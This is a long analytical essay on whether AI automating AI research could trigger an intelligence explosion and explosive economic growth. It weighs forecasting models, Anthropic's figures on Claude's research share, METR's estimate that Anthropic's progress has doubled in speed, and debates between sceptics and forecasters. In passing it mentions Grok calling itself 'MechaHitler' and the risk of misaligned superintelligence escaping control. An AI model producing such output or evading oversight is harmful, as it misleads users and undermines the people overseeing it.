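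Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, turn this into a forecast. They add an initial jump in research speed when full automation begins, a limit on how efficient software can become, and diminishing returns to running more researchers in parallel. Their range for the ratio is 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. If the probability is spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, the ratio has about a 58% chance of being above 1, so they are far from certain that progress would keep accelerating.

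They conclude that a software explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and they put the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. They measure progress at its recent rate, counting both better software and more computing power. This would be much less dramatic than Good's explosion, although three years is roughly the time between GPT-4 and the models that proved new theorems in 2026.

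The initial jump in speed may matter more than the ratio. Davidson and Houlden think full automation might at first make software progress about eight times faster. In the worked example, that would cut the first doubling from 12 months to 1.5. Even with β at 1.3, where each doubling takes longer than the last, there would be ten doublings before the pace fell back to one a year, a thousandfold improvement in less than four years. A ratio below 1 would therefore rule out a runaway explosion, but not a few years of very fast progress.

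### Ideas are getting harder to find

The main evidence against the explosion is that research in general takes more and more effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared the growth of research effort with its results in industries including farming, medicine and computer chips. By 2014, doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper also found that research productivity (growth per unit of research effort) across the US economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

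This is one of five reasons Thorstad gives for doubting that self-improving AI would keep accelerating. The others are that the claim is extraordinary and so needs unusually good evidence, that bottlenecks can hold back a process even when most of its parts speed up, that physical resources are limited, and that machines' performance has often risen only linearly while their computing power rose exponentially.

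The trend in Bloom and colleagues' data is real, but it doesn't answer the question by itself. The model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, since β is above zero in all three columns of the table. The answer depends on how quickly they get harder to find. For chips, research effort doubled a little over four times while density doubled more than 21 times, so the ratio was about 5. If chip designers had been programs running on the chips they designed, and nothing else had limited them, progress would have accelerated sharply. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 3, which makes the ratio about a third (if λ is 1), so an economy-wide loop of that kind would slow down.

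Ideas got harder to find in both chip design and the whole economy, but only in the economy did this happen fast enough to prevent an explosion. Research on AI software seems closer to chip design, because it concerns one technology that has improved very quickly. But β may not stay constant. If developers have already found most of the big savings, the ratio could start above 1 and later fall below it, and past data would not have shown this in advance.

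Thorstad's point about straight-line performance is weaker against a software explosion than against Good's version. If that pattern holds, an exponential rise in intelligence would need an even faster rise in its inputs. But the model doesn't require researchers to become more intelligent, since L can grow when the same chips run more copies. The objection is then about λ, or how useful another million copies would be.

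Thorstad and Forethought may disagree less about the burden of proof than they seem to. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth would accelerate for long enough to cause a break in human history. Forethought's central forecast requires acceleration for only a year or so. An economist who found the first claim absurd could still find the second fairly plausible. Similarly, a start-up can grow tenfold in a year without anyone expecting it to keep up that pace for a decade.

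### Waiting for experiments

A more specific objection is that AI research consists largely of running experiments, which need chips. A million artificial researchers sharing today's data centres would have plenty of ideas but spend most of their time waiting to test them.

How serious this is depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. The higher it is, the more one can make up for a shortage of the other. The next table assumes that researchers and computing power start out equally important and that the number of chips never changes.

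| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up from 100 times as many researchers | Largest speed-up from any number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |

With any elasticity below 1, computing power eventually sets a ceiling. But the ceiling is far higher at 0.8 than at 0.5, and it would be hard to tell those two values apart with the available data.

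Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from what leading AI companies had spent on researchers and on computing power. One method gave about 2.6, which would mean there is no ceiling. The other assumed that an experiment is informative only if it is large enough to resemble the leading models, which keep growing. It gave roughly zero, which would mean that extra researchers could achieve almost nothing without more chips.

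The disagreement is mostly about whether small experiments are good enough. Davidson argues that researchers could choose their experiments better and run smaller ones, and that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. He also argues that leading models have grown faster than companies' supply of chips, so developers can run fewer full-scale experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks only full-scale experiments count. It is less convincing about a future with a thousand times as many researchers, because nobody has seen research done under similar conditions. Some methods also look promising in small models but fail in large ones, and more thinking won't always reveal which ones will fail.

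Training time causes a similar delay. Artificial researchers may find an improvement in an afternoon, but some improvements can't make them more capable until a new training run is finished. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, but ability would then increase less each time. Other improvements, such as better software for running an existing model, need no retraining. Training time would therefore slow the loop but probably not stop it.

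These replies suggest that the ceiling might be high enough for a large speed-up, though none of them removes it. If it turned out to be low, a software explosion would turn into a slower industrial one, and the pace would depend on how fast companies could build chips and power stations.

### How much AI research AI does now

Until recently, this was theoretical, because AI did so little of the research. Most of the public evidence that AI now does more comes from one company, Anthropic. It has a commercial interest in describing its products as powerful, though it has also asked for laws to slow their development.

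The best-known figure is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 about Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator, says Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025 and just over 80% in May 2026.

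IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), another Chinese report, describes how Anthropic produced a second figure, which covers research as a whole. The company drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how people and AI shared the work on each type, and a separate copy of Claude rated the result on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At the top of the scale, AI works with no human involvement. One level down, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

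On this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously. At any one time, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform, as Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

The rise is striking, but Claude's rating of its own work is not very strong evidence. It might overrate itself, or miss work that people do in conversation and never write down. Comparing months is probably more reliable than relying on the level in any one month, as long as the raters make the same mistakes each time.

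Anthropic tests how well each new model can do one part of AI research, making the code that trains a small AI run faster. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the code three times faster on average, and in April 2026 a later one made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The company warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean that real training would become 52 times faster.

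In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their task was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, as someone worried about small experiments would expect.

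Claude is weaker at judging what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, acted as judge. It preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time in April, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the first result shows that Claude can often avoid a mistake that a person made, which is useful but far from having a better researcher's judgment.

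### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

If AI writes 90% of the code, the effect on research speed depends on how much of researchers' time coding used to take. Suppose it took 30% of a researcher's time, and AI now does nine tenths of it instantly. That saves 27% of the time, so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast, not ten times. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

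The law gives a similar answer for the 26% figure. If Claude instantly finished every task it led and did nothing else, research would be about 1.35 times faster. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true gain could be larger. But we can't calculate the gain from the share alone, because "collaboration" could mean that AI saved someone a week or ten minutes.

AI can also raise its share by doing things nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without AI, though, Anthropic might never have had anyone do it. If a team writes as much useful code as before and AI adds nine times as much code that is barely worth having, AI's share of the code goes from zero to 90% while research hardly gets faster.

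Anthropic accepts much of this. It said its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024, but that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. It has also run into the limit that Amdahl's law describes, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Still, the company argues that AI would bring "compounding acceleration" even if it never acquired good research judgment, because each person would direct more and more work. This seems wrong if judgment remains a fixed part of the job. If people still had to do 5% of the original work at their old speed, research could become at most 20 times faster. That would be an enormous gain, but research would then stop getting faster. For it to keep accelerating, AI has to take over the judgment as well, or keep finding ways to need less of it.

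Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work are an unreliable alternative. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce four times as much, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had several objections to an earlier survey at Anthropic, including its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR was also cautious because, in its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has since improved so much that the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but people may be no better at estimating their own speed.

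### Twice as fast

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looks at results instead of shares. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR's staff wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

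The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

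Bot Mutiny also reports METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is modest compared with 45 times as much code per engineer, but very large by the standards of any other industry, where few tools have ever raised the pace of research by two thirds within a year or so.

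Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, although it thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific importance, but "roughly two" gives readers a rather different impression from "not yet two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),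 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A doubling of the pace is real evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence about the ratio, because any large increase in research effort would raise the pace at first in all three columns of the worked example. Companies have also been buying more chips throughout, so some of the gain may not have come from software.

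As AI moves from helping with research tasks to leading them, that shift by itself makes research faster, even if ideas are getting harder to find so quickly that the loop would slow down under full automation. This kind of acceleration has to end when there are no more tasks to take over. Believers in an explosion would therefore expect a few more years of rising speed, and so should many sceptics.

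To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure software progress after automation is nearly complete, excluding the effect of new chips. Even then, the difference might be hard to detect. With a ratio of 1.25, software has to become 32 times more efficient before its growth rate doubles. METR's estimate of the present speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3, so even a doubling could fall within the uncertainty.

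## Would powerful AI transform the economy quickly?

Even if AI begins to improve itself, the economy may not speed up with it. A better model has little effect until somebody builds a useful product with it and people then change how they work. According to the main rival to the exponential views, these later steps will take decades, however fast the research goes.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made this case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for Knight Columbia, a research institute at Columbia University. The essay is the source of the "normalcy" story in Morris's framework. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and expect it to spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant, since they regard electricity and the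 internet as normal technologies too. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

### Four stages, four speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages of progress that people often treat as one. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slide deck *AI as Normal Technology*, on the World Bank's website, and the limits come from the essay.

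| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | The cost of computing, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | AI has to learn from real use, which is slow where mistakes are costly |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People have to change their habits and learn to avoid the risks |
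| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Companies, professions and laws have to reorganise |

The second stage is harder than it looks from games. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours because it could lose any number of games without doing any harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But that loop took over two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Organisations also rely on much unwritten knowledge, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company.

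For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust test scores as a guide to economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law more than the skills of practising it. The tasks whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing a legal filing, are the hardest to test because they have no single correct answer.

Adoption is slowest where safety matters. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of the software used decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, built by the health-software company Epic to predict sepsis, did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its apparent success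 had depended partly on the doctor's diagnosis.

Even in less risky work, many people who use AI use it only a little. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125–0.875 percentage points.

Electricity is the best historical example of slow adaptation. Factories saw little benefit from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor didn't save much. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to learn how to do this by experiment.

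Suppose a technology takes five years to invent, five to turn into products and twenty to spread. If AI made invention instant, the process would still take 25 years. In practice, the stages overlap and influence one another, but the example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor thought their argument would hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

### Why they set superintelligence aside

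Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they object to comparing AI with unaided people. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people gain it from AI as they did from earlier tools. They doubt that AI will ever be much more capable than people who use AI.

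They make two testable predictions. They say AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think most of the remaining error in both areas is due to chance, so greater intelligence could reduce it only a little.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against basing policy on superintelligence because precautions against it conflict with those suited to AI as a normal technology. To contain a superintelligence, a government might allow only a few companies to build powerful AI. If AI is a normal technology, this would concentrate power and leave everybody dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could do damage everywhere. They call this approach nonproliferation. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit harm wherever it occurs, through measures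 such as better email filters, stronger computer security and accident reporting. Most of these measures would help whether or not superintelligence arrives. They admit that one measure they favour, the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject choosing between the two futures by weighing their probabilities, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, and no precise model of how one would happen. In catastrophic misalignment, an AI system pursues something its developers and users never intended. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero.

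### The reply from the other side

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to the essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The group expects AI to begin repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years, which would make most estimates of AI's limits obsolete. It also answers the essay on its own terms.

AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may need years to approve a sepsis predictor, but its doctors can simply open ChatGPT. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Bad behaviour doesn't always put people off either, as millions kept consulting X's chatbot Grok after an updated version called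 itself "MechaHitler".

These figures have the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor complained about, since a doctor who asks ChatGPT one question a month counts as much as one who uses it for every patient. The reply is that hours of use are a poor measure too, because Amazon changed shopping even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it. Both points seem right. Still, doctors' use of AI shows that it can spread without an institution's approval, which was hardly possible with electric motors.

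The speed also depends on who adopts AI first. AI 2027's forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the armed forces, and much less on ordinary businesses. It has been right about AI companies, given how much of Anthropic's code Claude now writes. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission if governments are competing to build it.

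On products, the group points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades. AI took that long because it learns much less from each hour of experience, and that could change. One reader objected that human learners may be reusing abilities that evolution gave them. This weakens the comparison, though AI might also apply abilities from other training to a new task. But even a system that learned as efficiently as a person would still have to wait for the results of a five-year drug trial.

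The group mocks the idea that superintelligence is meaningless because intelligence has no single scale. Size has no single scale either, since a snake can be longer than a person but weigh less, yet nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is bigger than a person. In 1980, someone might have thought that professional pundits were as good at forecasting as anyone could be. Researchers then found amateurs who did better, and later found that teams with simple software did better still. This is a good reason not to assume that today's level is the limit. It doesn't show how far away the limit is, and the group concedes that forecasting was a well-chosen example.

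Its members agree that monitoring and ordinary security would control AI of roughly human ability. They compare a hostile superintelligence to a national spy agency, which a good password would not stop. An intelligence service with such enemies also has to ensure that its own staff are loyal, and the AI equivalent is alignment.

Their best argument concerns speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI catastrophe with nuclear war, which they don't consider speculative. But forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. In early March 2020, many people also treated a COVID pandemic as too speculative to act on, because predicting one required assumptions nobody had confirmed. Deep uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if it were absent.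 Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that it doesn't justify every costly precaution either.

The two groups nevertheless agree on many policies, including transparency requirements for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and international cooperation. The AI 2027 group describes its opponents as "maybe 75% allies".

### What has changed since 2025

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) now says the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, the case that matters most to his critics. The original essay had treated the speed of research as largely irrelevant to the economic effects. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work.

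In an interview quoted in Kling's (2026) *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan also says AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. He expects jobs to consist of the work left between those tasks, including deciding what to do next. He thinks people will be reluctant to leave such work to AI because of unknown dangers. This prediction depends as much on what people choose as on what AI can do, and competition could change their minds.

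In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. This research organisation will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, among other things. They say the gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended tasks is growing. In their first trials, they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

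They now call bottlenecks the starting point of the analysis. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, somebody should ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe, which is more useful than merely pointing to the delay. A limit that people can remove may not last for decades, so the forecast of slow change is also less secure.

### How full automation could make growth explode

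Economists approach the same dispute with models of growth. In a standard one, output depends on technology (A), capital such as machines and buildings (K), and labour (L):

output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

The exponents are roughly the shares of income that go to capital and to workers. If a country doubles its machines but not its workforce, output rises by only 32%, because there are too few people to use the new machines. Investment alone therefore can't sustain growth for long.

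AI that could do every job would remove this limit, because companies could build workers just as they build machines. Doubling the number of both would double output. Suppose an artificial worker, together with the chips, tools and buildings it needs, costs $100,000 and earns $60,000 a year after running costs. If its owners spend half of these earnings on more artificial workers, the workforce grows by 30% a year. If it earns only $20,000, the workforce grows by 10% a year.

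"Explosive" growth usually means growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate for the world economy. Tom Davidson used this threshold in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, as did Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in a 2023 review of the arguments.

New ideas could then make growth accelerate. Some of the artificial workers would do research, which would raise the level of technology, A, and make every other worker more productive. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy implies that doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 26%. That is too little to keep progress accelerating if the stock of machines is fixed. But here, doubling the stock of machines and artificial workers doubles output even without new ideas, so any contribution from research makes the growth rate rise.

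If the stock grew by 10% a year at first and research kept pace without delay, after 20 years the stock would be 27 times as large and growing by 30% a year. The formula gives an infinite stock after 30 years. As with other hyperbolic growth, something would stop the process before then.

This may have happened before, much more slowly. For most of history, more food led to more people, and more people had more ideas about how to grow food. That loop could explain why population followed von Foerster's hyperbola for so long. It broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Artificial workers could restore it, because their owners could turn extra output directly into extra workers.

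Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace people across most kinds of work, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They are unsure about regulation and physical bottlenecks in production, among other things.

### The last tenth of the work

The calculation above assumes that AI does everything. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus uses aircraft to show how much this matters. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output of each pilot, but removing the last pilot, as with a drone, means that the supply of pilots no longer limits output.

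Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI learns to do 90 of them instantly and at no cost. If everyone who used to do that work moves to the remaining ten hours of tasks, the same workforce can make ten times as much. Making AI even better at the tasks it already does won't raise output any further, which is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy.

| Share of the work AI does instantly | Largest possible output | Growth per year if the change takes 20 years |
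|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12.2% |
| 99% | 100 times | 25.9% |
| 100% | No limit from labour | – |

A tenfold rise in output is far short of unlimited growth, but at 2% growth a year it would take 116 years. So an economy with serious bottlenecks could still change radically within a generation, after which growth would fall back to whatever rate the slow tasks allowed.

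The table assumes, optimistically, that workers can move to the slow tasks right away, but accountants can't become nurses or electricians overnight. If nobody moved, output wouldn't rise at all, because each product would still need ten hours from the same small group. On the other hand, the table also assumes that customers want the same mix of work as before. They might buy more of what AI makes cheaply and less of everything else.

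In practice people seem to switch only a little to goods that become cheaper. The economist William Baumol and his colleagues argued that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending because their prices rise compared with everything else. A string quartet still needs four players, for instance, while factories need fewer workers every decade. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that those with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share. This effect had slowed growth in total consumption by only about 0.1% a year, but it could become much larger if AI made some things nearly free while others stayed as expensive as before. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that once AI does a task cheaply, economic value shifts to tasks it can't yet do.

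The economist Tyler Cowen expects human bottlenecks of this kind to hold growth to about 2.5% a year, up from about 2%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After 30 years, people would be about 16% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the simple model, AI could produce the same gain by doing about 14% of all work instantly. Cowen's forecast can therefore hold only if AI leaves most work to people or something blocks most of its benefits.

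Believers in fast growth reply that the slow share will shrink. Robots could do physical work, and AI Futures Project thinks superintelligent systems could help persuade governments to cut red tape. Each percentage point removed matters more than the one before, since cutting the slow share from 10% to 1% raises the limit tenfold, as much as cutting it from 100% to 10%. But the last few per cent may be the hardest to remove, because they are likely to include whatever people insist on doing themselves.

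### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus tested whether the US economy was already heading for a singularity. His model has two inputs, labour, which grows slowly, and what he calls information capital, which technology improves rapidly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, or how easily one can replace the other. Economists use the same kind of measure to judge whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

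If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth in output per person falls towards zero. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production. More output then pays for more information capital, which keeps improving, and growth accelerates without limit. This growth is a double exponential, like Kurzweil's, so output is finite at every date.

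In one simulation, labour stayed constant, the technology improved by 10% a year and the elasticity was 1.25. Growth became enormous, but only after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were also growing by 200% a year. Nearly all income went to the owners of capital, but total income grew so fast that workers' tiny share was still worth more every year.

Nordhaus then looked for signs of this process in US data, mostly up to 2014 or 2015. He defined the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year.

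| Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | An elasticity close to 1, and no reliable way to tell which side of it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
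| Capital is growing ever faster than output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a growing part of all capital | Yes, though the share of computers themselves had recently fallen | Positive |
| Official statistics are hiding fast growth | No broad rise in productivity outside information technology | Negative |

Neither of the two positive results suggested that acceleration was imminent. In the simulation, acceleration became obvious when capital received about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its rate since 2000, the United States would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to get there. Nordhaus also warned that capital's share might be rising for reasons unconnected with computers, such as housing.

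His conclusion that the singularity was not near was reasonable, and it is strong evidence that computers had not already started one, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do most jobs. The data end years before ChatGPT, and he extended past trends in a straight line, which would give too late a date if the trends were about to bend upwards. More fundamentally, machines may be poor substitutes for a worker until they can do all of the worker's tasks, and then become nearly perfect ones. The elasticity measured before such machines exist may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens afterwards.

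Nordhaus recognised this difficulty. He described employment as a race between machines that take over old tasks and innovations that create new ones. Innovation has kept up so far, but superintelligent machines could also automate the work of automating tasks, and might then take over tasks faster than new ones are created for people.

### The economy in late 2026

Companies are spending as if they expect AI to have extraordinary effects. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that building data centres, power systems and chips for AI will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages about 3.6% of US GDP a year, a larger share than railways, highways or telecommunications networks took in their booms. This spending supports the fast view only as evidence of what investors believe, and investors can be wrong, as they were when they paid for more railways than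 anyone needed.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that spending on data centres has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. The economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model to compare the actual economy with one without the data-centre boom. The effect is small partly because most of the equipment is imported, and imports don't add to US GDP. The economy was also close to full employment, so extra demand pushes up interest rates and discourages other investment, such as housing. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom brings the total to about 0.6%.

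In *What If?*, Furman warns that this model tends to show small effects, partly because it was fitted to calmer times. Even if the true figure were three times as high, it would be under 1% of GDP for the building itself. But the figure covers the cost of building AI, and the dispute is about what people can do with AI once they have it. Spending on power stations would also have been a poor guide to the value of electricity. The 0.3% is evidence against the claim that the building boom proves AI has already transformed the economy, but it is hardly any evidence against a forecast that AI will do so in the 2030s.

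Productivity is much more relevant to this question. Furman believes AI has begun to raise it slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find small effects. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. They also find that businesses are adopting AI quickly, although most still use it lightly or not at all.

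This is the best current evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adaptation is slow. Models that prove famous theorems have been available for months, with little sign of them in the national accounts. It also counts against Altman's claim that the world is already in the singularity, if that claim includes the economy. It doesn't refute the AI 2027 group, who expect the big effects to come after AI takes over AI research. Much of the Federal Reserve paper's analysis also dates from June, before the latest models came out.

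The November jobs figures are harder to interpret. HRD America reported in December that US unemployment was 4.0% and that employers had cut a net 6,000 jobs. With about 160 million people on US payrolls, a change of 6,000 is far too small to distinguish from survey error. The unemployment rate is low by historical standards, so AI clearly hasn't caused mass unemployment. That supports the slow view, but only modestly, because Furman estimates that data-centre building and the rise in share prices have together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. New demand from investment and the stock market could be offsetting some job losses from AI, which would become more visible if the boom ended. Weak hiring might be an early sign that AI is replacing workers, but one month of data isn't enough to distinguish that from an ordinary slowdown.

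ChatGPT's growth is the best statistic in support of a fast transformation. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion at its developer conference in September 2026. That is about one person in seven, less than four years after the launch. This growth shows that early adoption can be much faster for AI than it was for electricity, which needed wires in every building.

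Growth in weekly users doesn't show that adaptation is equally fast, because a weekly user may only ask for one recipe. The number of users will also soon stop being informative. If it kept growing by half each year, it would exceed the world's population in about five years, so it has to level off even if AI becomes far more important to the economy. Repeating the 2024 estimate of working hours would better measure how far AI has changed people's jobs.

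## What experts have predicted, and how past predictions turned out

Many experts who expect human-level AI don't expect superintelligence or an intelligence explosion to follow quickly. Two surveys show this, because each had separate questions about when human-level AI would arrive and what would happen afterwards.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to four groups: people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, people from two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied (31%), with response rates from 10% in the Greek group to 65% in the AGI group. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and one expert objected that nobody could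 say what a typical human was.

The median respondent put the chance at 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon, if such machines existed, others would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 75% within 30, so the typical respondent expected superintelligence but did not expect it to follow suddenly.

The 75% figure depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 respondents, 72 came from the AGI conferences, and their median was 90%, compared with 50% for the most cited authors. The two groups' dates for human-level AI were only ten years apart (2040 and 2050).

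Respondents also picked the kinds of research they thought would contribute most. Cognitive science came first, with 48%, ahead of neural networks (40%) and large datasets (36%). Today's models are based far more on the last two, so some of these experts may turn out to be right about the date but wrong about which research mattered most.

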